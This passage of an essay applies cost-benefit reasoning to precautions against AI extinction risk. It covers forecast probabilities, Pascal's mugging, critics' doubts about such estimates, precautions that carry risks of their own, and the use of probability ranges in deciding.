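L is the loss that the precaution would avert, which may be much less than the loss from the whole disaster. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure costing $100 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year, would then be worth its cost at any probability above 0.125% if it were certain to work. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% is just below that threshold. If the same measure removed only 1% of the danger, the threshold would be 12.5%, and only the concerned group would support it. For expensive restrictions on AI, how well they would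 work can therefore matter as much as the probability of catastrophe, and a forecast of extinction doesn't measure that. K, the cost of the precaution, also has to include what people would give up, such as medicines that AI might have helped to discover.

### Stakes so large that any probability is enough

Under the formula, with the same value for a life, a $1 billion project that would certainly prevent extinction is worth funding if the danger has a probability above 1 in 80 million. If we also count everyone who might live in the future, L becomes so large that almost any probability above zero is enough. Policy would then depend on who could describe the largest disaster, which is the same problem as in Pascal's mugging.

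Price answers that experts' probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This is true even of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose 0.12% is nearly 100,000 times 1 in 80 million. But his answer assumes that such probabilities are meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a reissue of their earlier essay, where they say the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything. They think a government must be able to explain its reasons to the public, especially when a policy burdens some people much more than others, as with limits on freely available AI models.

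A stated probability is not evidence. Still, a government that rejects a precaution because the danger is too improbable has also made a judgement about probability, and it too should be able to explain that judgement.

Ignoring any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million, is one way to block Pascal's mugging, but it would also mean ignoring a thousand separate dangers that are each just below the cut-off, even though together they would carry a risk of almost 0.1%.

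A better answer is that precautions can cause disasters as well as prevent them. Restricting AI might slow research that would have stopped a pandemic, for instance. Harford worries that attention to AI is already distracting people from nuclear war, disease and financial collapse. If a precaution adds a probability q of an equally large loss, it pays only when

$$(p - q)L > K$$

If p is one in a billion, nobody can tell whether q is larger or smaller, so we cannot use the enormous stakes to decide what to do. If p is several per cent and comes from evidence about a mechanism, q is less likely to cancel it. This explains, without a probability cut-off, why we should act on a measured crack in a bridge but not on a stranger's invented threat.

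The remaining difficulty is that people do not know p for AI even roughly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving a range. Its *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Such a range is enough to decide on a precaution if it lies entirely on one side of K/L. If K/L falls inside the range, it may be worth paying for more evidence before deciding, if the danger leaves time to do so.
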